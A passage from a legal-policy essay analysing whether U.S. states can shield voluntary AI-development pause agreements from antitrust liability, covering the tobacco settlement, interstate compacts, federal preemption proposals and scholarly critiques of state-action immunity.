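Frazier is also writing about rules that states impose on developers. A statute that lets willing developers agree to stop training imposes nothing on a Texas lab that prefers to continue, so a challenger would struggle to show that California was controlling conduct there. An approved agreement is therefore probably safer than a direct order under the Commerce Clause, although the order is safer under antitrust law. This gives states another reason to order only what they must and rely on agreements for the rest.

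### The tobacco settlement

The closest thing to a nationwide output limit under state authority is the 1998 settlement between the cigarette companies and 46 states. The states had sued over the health costs of smoking. In 1997 the companies and the states' attorneys general asked Congress to approve a national deal with an antitrust exemption. The FTC chairman told the Senate that the exemption was vague and "largely unprecedented", and Congress rejected the deal the next spring. The four largest companies, which sold about 98 percent of the country's cigarettes, then settled with the states directly, without an antitrust exemption, for about $200 billion over 25 years.

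The companies expected to raise prices to pay for this and feared that smaller rivals would undercut them. The settlement therefore discouraged small companies that joined early from growing, by charging them nothing unless their market share rose above roughly its old level. States also passed laws requiring companies that stayed out to put a similar amount per cigarette into escrow for up to 25 years, which removed their advantage. Wholesalers alleged that the four companies could have covered their payments by charging 19 cents more a pack, but instead raised prices by 45 cents and later by another 31.

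Wholesalers, importers and smokers sued, claiming that the states had helped create a cartel. The Third Circuit decided the first major appeal in *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Company, Inc. v. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2001). The Second Circuit ruled on New York's part of the scheme in *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2004), and again after a trial in *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010). The Ninth Circuit decided *Sanders* between those two rulings.

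| Decision | Did *Parker* protect the scheme? | Were the companies protected? |
|---|---|---|
| *Bedell*, 2001 | No; the states did not supervise prices or output | Yes, under *Noerr-Pennington* |
| *Freedom Holdings*, 2004 | No, if the importers' allegations were true | Not at issue, because the importers sued state officials |
| *Sanders*, 2007 | Yes, for the state's own acts | Yes, under *Noerr-Pennington* |
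| *Freedom Holdings*, 2010 | Yes, for New York's statutes | Not at issue; the court did not rule on the settlement itself |

The courts disagreed about who had restrained competition. The Third Circuit thought the companies had, by taking advantage of a market that the states had rearranged for them. It therefore applied both *Midcal* tests. The scheme passed the first because governors, attorneys general, courts and legislatures had publicly supported it. It failed the second because the states, though they could inspect the companies' records and enforce the settlement in court, had no power to object to a price increase.

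The Ninth Circuit thought California itself had acted, through its attorney general and legislature, so the state did not have to show that it supervised anything. The Eighth Circuit also found a state immune, according to FindLaw's *Grand River Enterprises Six Nations, Ltd. v. Beebe* (2009).

The Second Circuit changed its answer because the trial evidence showed a milder effect than the importers had alleged. In 2004 it had to accept their allegations as true, and it warned of a "permanent, nationwide cartel". The trial showed that companies outside the settlement had increased their market share from 0.4 percent in 1997 to 8.1 percent in 2003, and still had 5.4 percent in 2007. The court concluded that New York's laws had worked much like a flat tax on cigarettes, which needs no private agreement.

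In *Bedell*, the court denied *Parker* immunity even though forty-six states had signed the settlement, because none of them reviewed the companies' prices. Adding more states does not make up for missing supervision, so an AI pause approved by ten states would be no safer from antitrust liability than one approved by a single state if nobody examined its terms.

Developers also could not count on *Noerr-Pennington*, the defense that protected the cigarette companies. It applied because those companies had negotiated with governments and the restraint came from what the governments did. The Ninth Circuit drew on an earlier decision under which the doctrine does not cover "simply government approval of private conduct", which fairly describes a pause that developers write and a state approves. The developers' position would be closer to the cigarette companies' if a state with a genuine legal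 claim over a dangerous model sued them and made a pause one of its terms for settling. Even then, *Sanders* would not protect a further agreement that the developers made among themselves.

### Several states acting together

The best reason to involve more states is that each can exempt the pause from its own antitrust law, which leaves fewer attorneys general able to sue. In September, legislators from California, Illinois and New York called for a shared pacing framework. They could begin by passing the same statute in all three states, and each state would have its own official review the agreement.

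Parallel statutes can produce conflicting orders. Suppose California approves a pause of 90 days and New York approves the same pause for 60. After the sixtieth day, California's order should still support the federal defense. But New York's exemption would have ended, and customers there could sue under New York law. Developers would probably end the pause everywhere when the shortest order expired.

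States could reduce such conflicts, and save money, by sharing one technical staff to repeat the safety tests and hold a single hearing. Each state's official would then decide on the same record, but would still have to make a real decision instead of signing whatever the shared staff recommended. The Supreme Court has not addressed in its supervision cases whether a body belonging to several states can stand in for "the State itself".

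An interstate compact would go further. A compact is a contract between states, and it can set up a joint commission whose decisions bind them. The Constitution bars states from making one "without the Consent of Congress", but since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893) the Supreme Court has required consent only for compacts that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it upheld a tax compact that Congress had never approved. The compact gave its members no powers they lacked on their own, each state could choose whether to adopt the commission's rules, and any state could leave. In 2010, the Fifth Circuit rejected a Compact Clause challenge to the tobacco settlement, which Congress had also never approved.

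Matching statutes are even less likely to need Congress's consent. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the Court doubted that the similar banking laws of Massachusetts and Connecticut amounted to a compact, because there was no joint body and each state could repeal its law when it liked. An AI commission that only tested models and gave advice would probably not need consent either. A commission that could order a nationwide pause, and that no state could leave, might well need it, since the pace of AI development affects national defense.

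The states would have much more power if Congress consented to their compact. Under *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), consent turns a compact into federal law if Congress could have legislated on the subject itself. A compact that expressly protected an approved pause could then override the antitrust laws of states that had never joined, which no state can do alone. Congress can also permit state regulation that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. In 1996 it consented to a compact under which the six New England states set minimum prices for milk, including milk from farms outside the region. A federal appeals court upheld the compact in 1999 because Congress had authorized it. The compact ended in 2001, when Congress let its consent expire.

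Congress's resolution consenting to an AI compact should name the Sherman Act, because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. A Congress that would pass such a resolution could also exempt the pause directly, but some members might find it easier to let willing states supervise a pause than to endorse one themselves.

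## Could the federal government take the protection away?

Congress could take the protection away by passing a statute that displaces, or preempts, the state law behind a pause. State-action immunity protects companies that carry out a state's policy, and the developers would no longer have one to carry out. State officials would also lose their power to approve or change the pause, leaving only a private agreement to hold products back.

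Congress could also leave the state law in place and amend the Sherman Act, which *Parker* interpreted. One sentence applying section 1 to agreements among frontier developers "whether or not a state has approved them" would be enough. Preemption is the more likely danger because it can happen by accident. Legislators focused on safety reports may not notice that preemption also removes an antitrust defense.

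A president cannot do either of these things by executive order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because a president's orders need a basis in the Constitution or an act of Congress. Existing statutes do give the executive branch some power over AI models. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). But that action did not cancel any state's law.

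### The administration's campaign against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic laws and threatened to restrict broadband money and other grants to states with such laws. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

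The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Its best-known opportunity came in Colorado, where xAI sued in April 2026 to block a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and more business-friendly. The replacement left the court little reason to rule on the original law. The lawsuit was not the only reason for the change, since Colorado had already postponed the law while legislators tried to rewrite it.

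In mid-June, ABC News reported that there was no indication the White House had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld any money. This seems to conflict with the Colorado case, in which the federal government joined a company's lawsuit, unless the report counted only lawsuits the government brought itself.

Political pressure has had more effect on laws about frontier models. In March 2026, State Senator Ken Yager of Tennessee promoted a bill that covered both frontier models and companion chatbots. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment removing the frontier-model rules, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in federal broadband funds. A state that lost a grant could sue, because the executive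 branch generally may not add grant conditions that Congress has not authorized, but legislators may still prefer not to take the risk. Illinois passed its audit law almost unanimously despite the threat.

None of this would end the immunity of a pause that a state had already approved. To challenge such a pause directly, the Justice Department could bring an ordinary antitrust suit against the developers and argue that the state had not supervised them properly. Federal agencies brought the cases against the truckers and the title insurers, and they would not need an executive order to bring another.

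### Would a pause law survive the federal bills?

Congress has rejected preemption before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach preemption to defense legislation also failed, according to PYMNTS. The 2026 proposals are more ambitious because they would create federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

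In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would leave in place laws of general applicability, common-law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office.

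A pause on training falls within the ordinary meaning of "development". A pause on release sounds more like deployment, but the draft defines development to include "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether a model meets safety thresholds. Developers could reply that a statute that only permits agreements regulates no one. But Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does rather than how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, so California tried banning the sale of certain meat. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. On that approach, a state law under which officials set the terms for stopping and resuming training would probably be struck down too. An agreement to withdraw a model already on the market might survive.

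Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version in July, the FRONTIER Act, which is now the main AI safety bill before Congress. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The sponsors were aiming at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the same office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

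Pauses are not on that list, and a statute that lets willing developers apply for approval imposes nothing on developers who don't apply. The state's supervision is at risk, however, because it relies on requirements that resemble those section 9 covers. In the earlier example of four developers, Birch had to report its failed test, the Office repeated part of it, and work could resume only once the Office was satisfied. Section 9 covers incident reporting, outside evaluation and an approval "as a condition of" release. A court might therefore leave the state's permission in place but strike down the requirements that gave officials their evidence, in which case the pause would fail the active-supervision test.

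A legislature could reduce that risk by making the duties conditions of approval. A developer that refused to hand over its test results would not be fined, but its approval would lapse. Officials would keep the power to reject or end the agreement, which *Patrick* requires, and developers could give up the immunity if they found the conditions too burdensome. A court that looked past the wording, as in *Harris*, might still treat the conditions as obligations. But it would be easier to argue that they are voluntary than it was in *Harris*, because the developers would have asked for the arrangement and the slaughterhouses had not.

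Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October, would be a greater threat to a state pause than the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft treats state frontier laws much as the FRONTIER Act does, but would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

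Under a ban like that, developers would have to make two conflicting arguments. To avoid preemption, they would say that they had suspended their models voluntarily and the state had only agreed, but to keep their immunity, they would have to show under *Ticor* that the pause was "the State's own". The more thoroughly officials had rewritten the agreement, the stronger the antitrust defense would be, but the more the pause would look like a forbidden suspension.

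| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Would an approved pause agreement survive? | Would a state order to stop training survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Probably not | No |
| FRONTIER Act | "New substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Possibly, if officials get their evidence by consent | Possibly |
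| Anthropic's leaked draft | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, plus suspensions over catastrophic risk | Doubtful | No |

The FRONTIER Act's effect on a state order is uncertain because another section lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill makes this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to stop a model on that ground, but it does not mention state officials. Courts can still find that a federal law preempts a state law that obstructs it, even if Congress did not say so. A developer could argue that Congress carefully limited emergency orders, for example by making them expire after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding, and that a longer state order would undermine those limits. The bill might also leave in place California's proposed cap on computing power for self-improving AI but preempt the monthly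 reporting requirement that officials would need to enforce it.

Supporters of preemption sometimes read it into much weaker language. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would have a federal center help agencies develop "voluntary best practices". Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that this would let agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state laws by implication. Courts usually require much more extensive federal rules before they find that state laws are displaced this way, and voluntary advice leaves plenty of room for a state law.

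### One national rule or many?

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". They also want to spare developers a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bullock, who works on AI law at the research institute LawAI, adds that no state can match the federal government's staff, expertise and experience in writing complex rules. That argument is especially strong for a pause, because a state office that cannot evaluate a model is likely to fail the supervision test, which a federal order to stop would not have to pass.

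Even so, Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a broad ban could lock in the rules of 2026 while models became more dangerous. He would accept a one-to-one trade, with federal audits replacing state audits and federal incident reports replacing state ones. By that standard, Congress should not preempt state-supervised pauses, because neither of the Obernolte–Trahan proposals includes a federal procedure for approving them.

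The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would fill part of the gap. If several models could help someone build a biological weapon, the commerce secretary could order each developer to stop, and none would need antitrust immunity. But the secretary must first find that the risk is "present or impending". Developers who wanted to pause earlier, because a test showed that the next generation of models might be dangerous, would have no federal official to ask. Developers would also depend on one person's judgment, whereas those turned down by California could apply to New York.

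The November 2026 midterm elections make sweeping preemption less likely but do not rule it out. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) last recorded its status. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then decide which bills reach a vote, and many of them represent states whose laws preemption would displace.

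Opposition also crosses party lines. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But Trump can veto any AI bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. To get strong federal safety rules before 2029, they may have to accept some preemption in exchange for his signature.

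### What happens to an agreement already running?

Suppose California approves a 90-day pause, and a federal statute displaces California's law on day 30. The first 30 days should remain protected because, under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), courts presume that a new statute does not attach liability to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. From day 31, the developers are carrying out a private agreement without the state's protection, even though it was lawful when they signed it. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* faced the same problem because they kept buying after the recovery act expired.

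The developers may not know that day 31 has arrived. If the federal statute is as ambiguous as section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, a court might take two years to decide that the statute displaced California's law. The ruling would normally apply from the date the statute took effect, not from the date of the decision. In the earlier example, the last two months of the pause could cost the developers $360 million in tripled damages. The developers could argue that they relied on a state order in good faith, but the Sherman Act contains no general exception for good-faith reliance.

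A careful agreement would therefore end automatically as soon as one of these things happened:

- the state repealed its law or withdrew its approval;
- a court blocked the law, even temporarily;
- a federal statute that arguably displaced the law took effect.

The last trigger deliberately gives up some weeks of a pause that might have been lawful to avoid years of uncertainty about damages. The developers could ask a court to declare that the state law was still valid, and restart the pause under a new approval if they won.

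To end the agreement, each developer should tell the others in writing that it no longer considers itself bound, because a company that wants to show it has left a conspiracy needs evidence that it acted against the plan and told the others. As at the end of any approved pause, the developers should not agree on a date for resuming work. Alder could still hold back its own model if it thought the model was dangerous, but it could no longer count on Birch to wait, and the race that the pause was meant to prevent could restart within days.

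Congress could avoid this abrupt ending. From 1937 it let states authorize manufacturers to fix minimum retail prices by contract. When it withdrew that permission in December 1975, it delayed the change for 90 days, which gave companies time to end their contracts. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no such delay and makes no exception for agreements that a state has already approved. A state or developer that wanted one could ask the sponsors to add a sentence like this:

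> Nothing in this section affects a State's authority to approve and supervise voluntary agreements among frontier developers to suspend the training, release or internal use of a model, or its authority to require the information needed for that supervision.

The sentence would protect the state's power to collect evidence and to approve, and a pause already running could continue to its end date. It would not grant immunity, and developers would still have to satisfy both tests.

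## Should states be able to grant this immunity?

Congress could abolish state-action immunity, but it has left the doctrine in place since 1943. Scholars have long disputed whether states should have this power. Critics mainly object that a state can shift the burden of its policies onto people elsewhere, and that an industry can persuade a legislature to enact the restraint it wants. Both objections would apply if California approved a pause at the request of companies based there.

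### Who pays for a state's policy?

California's raisin program enriched the state's growers, mostly at the expense of shoppers in other states. Easterbrook (1983), in *Antitrust and the Economics of Federalism*, objected to this kind of arrangement because residents overcharged by their own state can vote out its leaders or move away, but buyers in other states can do neither. Garland (1987), in *Antitrust and State Action*, reports that Easterbrook wanted antitrust law to override inefficient state regulation only when the overcharge falls on buyers in other states.

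Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people in other states a spillover. Inman and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Making sense of the antitrust state-action doctrine*, weigh economic efficiency against political participation. An overcharge paid by people in other states harms both, because they pay too much and cannot vote in the state responsible. In 2003 an FTC task force drew on this concern and recommended that the agency encourage courts to recognize the problem when spillovers are overwhelming. Rossi (2005), in *Political Bargaining and Judicial Intervention in Constitutional and Antitrust Federalism*, argues that the immunity doctrine and the dormant Commerce Clause should both deter state laws that impose costs on outsiders. The Supreme Court has not adopted a spillover exception to *Parker*, so a subscriber in Ohio could not rely on one today.

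The objection is less straightforward for AI than for raisins. Suppose California has 12 percent of the country's subscribers, which is about its share of the population. In the earlier example, a three-month pause cost 60 million subscribers $180 million. Californians would bear $21.6 million of that and subscribers in other states $158.4 million, so an official who cared only about Californians would ignore most of the cost.

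The same official would also ignore most of the benefit. Suppose the pause reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and this reduction is worth $300 million to the country, spread evenly over the population. Californians receive $36 million of it. The state official compares this $36 million benefit with a $21.6 million cost, while a national official compares $300 million with $180 million. The ratio of benefit to cost is the same, and both approve the pause.

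A state therefore makes the wrong decision when costs and benefits spill over to other states in different proportions. This could happen in California because many of the developers are there. For simplicity, the table assumes that all of their gains and losses stay in the state.

| Type of pause | Net effect on California | Net effect on the country | What California does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves safety; no effect on developers' profits | $36m − $21.6m = +$14.4m | $300m − $180m = +$120m | Approves a good pause |
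| Does nothing for safety; adds $60m to developers' profits | $60m − $21.6m = +$38.4m | $60m − $180m = −$120m | Approves a bad pause |
| Improves safety; costs developers $30m | $36m − $21.6m − $30m = −$15.6m | $300m − $180m − $30m = +$90m | Rejects a good pause |

The useless but profitable pause repeats the raisin problem. The developers' shareholders live in many places, so California would not keep all $60 million, but it would tax some of it. The costly but useful pause shows the opposite error, in which a state does too little because outsiders get most of the benefit. That error may be at least as likely with AI. California has about half a percent of the world's population, so if a pause prevented a worldwide catastrophe, nearly all the people it saved would live elsewhere.

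The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The State Antitrust Paradox* proposes that states protect their own residents by using antitrust law to challenge restraints that other states have authorized. *ARC America* already leaves some room for this, as in the hypothetical suit by Texas. But the Texas attorney general would have the same reason as California's officials to consider only local harms and benefits, and one successful suit could end a pause that most states wanted.

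Meese would go further than limiting exported costs. Meese (2015), in *Antitrust Federalism & State Restraints*, distinguishes states that authorize companies to restrain trade from states that compel them to. According to *Federalism and Preemption of State-Created Restraints*, Meese argues that respect for state sovereignty should not stop the Sherman Act from displacing restraints that states create. If courts accepted that argument, a state might lose the power to order a pause as well as to approve one.

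### What if the industry wrote the law?

An industry has "captured" its regulators when they serve its interests instead of the public's. In *A Capture Theory of Antitrust Federalism* (1986), the law professor John Wiley argued that the Supreme Court's two tests do not prevent this. The tests stop a state from handing its power to private companies, but an industry can also capture the legislature and have it write the restraint into law. Wiley proposed that courts strike down a state regulation if it met both of these conditions:

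- it restrains competition without directly addressing a substantial market inefficiency; and
- it results from the decisive political efforts of producers who stand to profit from it.

A pause law might well meet the second condition, since developers have already asked Washington for protection. It might not meet the first, because developers do not bear all of the risk their models pose to people who never bought them, and economists consider that a standard market failure. A well-designed pause could therefore survive Wiley's test. But a judge would first have to decide how dangerous the models were and whether a milder restriction would be enough, and courts refused to weigh that kind of safety argument in *Professional Engineers*.

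Garland, then a lawyer in private practice and later US attorney general, thought judges should not ask such questions about state laws. They had done so in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it considered the limit unreasonable. The Court abandoned that approach in the 1930s, and Garland thought Wiley's test would revive it through antitrust law. Wiley answered that Congress can correct a court's reading of a statute, whereas *Lochner* interpreted the Constitution. Garland replied that the courts would still decide who had to ask Congress to change the law.

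Garland also argued that the test would punish political speech. If a company's lobbying could make a law invalid, the company would have no reason to lobby for it. Developers who wanted a pause law to survive would have to stay silent, even though they know more than anyone about how a pause could work. It would also be hard to tell who had captured a law. Garland gives the example of a rule requiring airbags in new cars, which both the insurance industry and a consumer group supported. Safety campaigners and the leading AI companies might support the same pause for different reasons, and a judge would have to decide whose support had been decisive.

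These are good reasons not to let judges search for capture, but they are a less convincing answer to Easterbrook, because the political process that Garland wants courts to respect gives no vote to people in other states. Day makes a related criticism of *Parker* in *State Power and Anticompetitive Conduct*. The doctrine relies on elections to stop states from abusing their power, but some of the people harmed have little political influence. Day's examples include prisoners who must buy medicine and snacks from a single seller, and Vietnamese manicurists who must take a licensing exam in English. Most AI subscribers are much better off than these groups, but subscribers outside California could not vote against the officials who approved a pause there.

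### Does it matter who makes the decision?

*The Scope of Antitrust Process* (Elhauge 1991) defends the doctrine on the ground that antitrust law assumes only that people who would profit from a restraint on competition can't be trusted to choose it, not that every restraint harms the public. It argues that federal courts should therefore review a restraint whenever people with a financial interest control its terms, but not if politically accountable officials with no financial interest approve its substance before it takes effect.

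Elhauge's account fits most of the cases. The raisin growers won because a public commission could overrule them, and the Kentucky movers lost because nobody really reviewed their rates. The account also fits the decision on practitioner-run boards, which came 24 years after it. Elhauge accepts that industries sometimes capture officials, but thinks this should be compared with the alternatives. Letting judges decide which laws result from capture would let them choose the policy, and it is not obvious that they would choose better. Disinterested officials can still supervise badly, though, as they did with some of the merged hospitals.

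The theory works less well for spillovers. Elhauge recognizes that accountability to local voters can give a government a financial interest in a restraint that outsiders pay for. A California official who owns no AI shares still answers to voters whose schools receive taxes from AI companies. Part of Elhauge's answer is that courts can review such laws under the dormant Commerce Clause. That answer is weaker now than it was in 1991, because in the pork case the Supreme Court rejected the broadest reading of the clause and divided over how to weigh a law's costs to other states.

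Allensworth (2016), in *The New Antitrust Federalism*, argues that the doctrine began as a boundary between state and federal power, but that courts now judge the procedure by which an agency reaches its decision. For an AI pause, this means the state has to demonstrate accountability. If an official signs an order and explains it, voters know whom to blame for a pause that was useless or too long. The disadvantage is more litigation, because a doctrine that depends on procedure gives lawyers more to argue about. Elhauge counted 83 published federal opinions citing *Parker* from 1943 to 1970 and 384 from 1981 to late 1990.

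### Should the FTC be able to overrule a state?

*Parker* interpreted the Sherman Act, but the FTC enforces the Federal Trade Commission Act, whose section 5 bans unfair methods of competition. Crane and Hester argue in *State Action Immunity and Section 5 of the FTC Act* that the FTC should be able to override anticompetitive state laws under section 5. They rely on the act's history and on the differences between an expert agency and the courts that enforce the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court has mentioned this possibility but has not ruled on it. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), a federal appeals court rejected the FTC's attempt to override state restrictions on optometrists, holding that a state acting as a sovereign is not a "person" under the act.

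The proposal would address the spillover problem by letting one agency weigh the national effects of a state's restraint. Developers would also not face triple damages from subscribers if the FTC disapproved of their pause, because private parties cannot sue under section 5.

But the proposal would let a federal agency end a state-approved pause without a new act of Congress, something a president cannot do by executive order. The president appoints the FTC's members, and its current chair has been openly suspicious of developers who want both regulation and antitrust protection. Members may also disagree with a state about the danger, a subject on which the FTC has no special expertise. If states should be allowed to act because the federal government has not, it makes little sense to give a federal agency a veto.

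### Do AI companies deserve special treatment?

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, opposes special legal treatment for AI companies in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that the companies are seeking antitrust immunity, their own regulator and preemption of state laws to escape the laws that apply to everyone else. In her view, those laws already discourage dangerous products. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. A company that sells shares must disclose major risks, and if investors then refuse to fund a dangerous product, the company will not build it.

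Teachout also argues that companies do not need to collude to share safety information. If they could collude, they might form a cartel that no longer faced pressure from lawsuits. She wants many independent enforcers, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, so that an industry that captures one enforcer does not control the rest.

This is a strong argument against a general exemption, but liability works poorly when the possible harm is larger than the company. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer can lose only $500 billion, so its expected loss is $5 billion. If a pause would cost $10 billion, the developer will keep going, even though the pause would be worth twice that to society. Investors do not seem especially frightened either. Karpf notes that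 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market.

State-action immunity is also narrower than the special treatment Teachout describes. It protects developers from federal antitrust claims but not from lawsuits by people their models have injured. A state-supervised pause would leave a state official in charge of the agreement, so it fits her preference for decentralized power better than a federal exemption would. But private plaintiffs could not bring federal antitrust suits over the approved pause, and such suits are one of the tools she wants to keep.

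Hanley and Rao reject an exemption and offer their structure for safety talks as a temporary measure "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Talks without an exemption are probably enough for warnings and common tests, so a state should reserve immunity for agreements that need it, such as a binding promise to stop training.

One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's respondents worried that if regulators accepted safety as an excuse for limiting competition, they would soon have to consider many other social and economic goals. That worry is reasonable for antitrust agencies and judges, but it supports leaving the choice to legislatures, which weigh competition against other goals all the time. State-action immunity lets them do so without changing what courts ask in ordinary antitrust cases.

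### Acting before Congress does

Congress could pass a law protecting safety cooperation, and Lawfare suggests modeling it on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. But Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that Congress had failed to pass any comprehensive AI safety law despite years of bipartisan efforts. Developers who discover a dangerous capability before Congress acts may need an agreement immediately, and only a state could authorize one without new federal legislation.

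State laws can also serve as models for Congress. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", under which federal law would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the beginnings of a harmonized approach. If a state successfully supervised a pause, Congress would learn whether officials could verify that developers had stopped, and how long the review took.

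However, an experiment with a pause would affect far more people than most state experiments do. Frazier told Axios that the federal government could have learned from Oklahoma's free AI literacy training and Utah's regulatory sandboxes. Useless courses in Oklahoma would mainly hurt Oklahoma, but if California approved a useless pause, the whole country would have to wait for better models.

### Which safeguards answer which objection?

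States should keep this power, at least until Congress creates its own way to approve a pause. The objections are better reasons to limit how states use it than to abolish it, because the drawbacks can be small compared with the harm a justified pause might prevent. The table matches each objection with the safeguard that best addresses it.

| Objection | Safeguard | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
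| People in other states bear the cost | Officials count costs and benefits nationwide, and people from any state can testify and challenge the order | Outsiders still have no vote |
| The industry captured the legislature | Approvals expire, and officials hear from excluded developers and customers | The industry can lobby for renewal |
| The companies choose their own restraint | A disinterested official decides before it takes effect | Officials depend on the companies for information |
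| Nobody is accountable | A named official publishes written reasons | Some of the evidence must stay secret |
| AI companies escape ordinary law | The statute preserves injury, consumer-protection and criminal claims | Private plaintiffs lose federal antitrust claims over the approved conduct |
| Safety talks need no exemption | The state approves only agreements that carry serious antitrust risk | Companies may disagree about which agreements those are |

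The sample statute discussed earlier already contains several of these safeguards, but it does not tell officials whose interests to count. A legislature could add a sentence such as this:

> The Office may approve a pause only if it finds that the expected safety benefits exceed the expected costs, giving equal weight to people in every state and no weight to developers' profits from reduced competition.

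Under this rule, the Office would reject the pause that did nothing for safety, because its only benefit was higher profits. It would approve the one that cost developers $30 million, because the benefit to the whole country was larger than all the costs. The rule would correct both errors that spillovers cause.

The arithmetic would be much less certain in practice, because nobody can know that a pause is worth $300 million. An official who wanted to approve the pause could assume a larger number. The Office should therefore publish the evidence behind its estimate, including which test the model failed and what the developers would do with the extra time. A resident of Ohio could then challenge weak evidence in California's courts, although those courts would probably defer to the Office on close questions.

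That resident would get a vote only if Ohio joined an interstate compact or Congress took over the decision. A federal approval procedure would be better than California's on this point if its officials had the independence and technical staff to use it. A federal law that preempted state approvals without replacing them would spare people in other states the harm from bad pauses, but it would also deprive them of the safety benefits of good ones.
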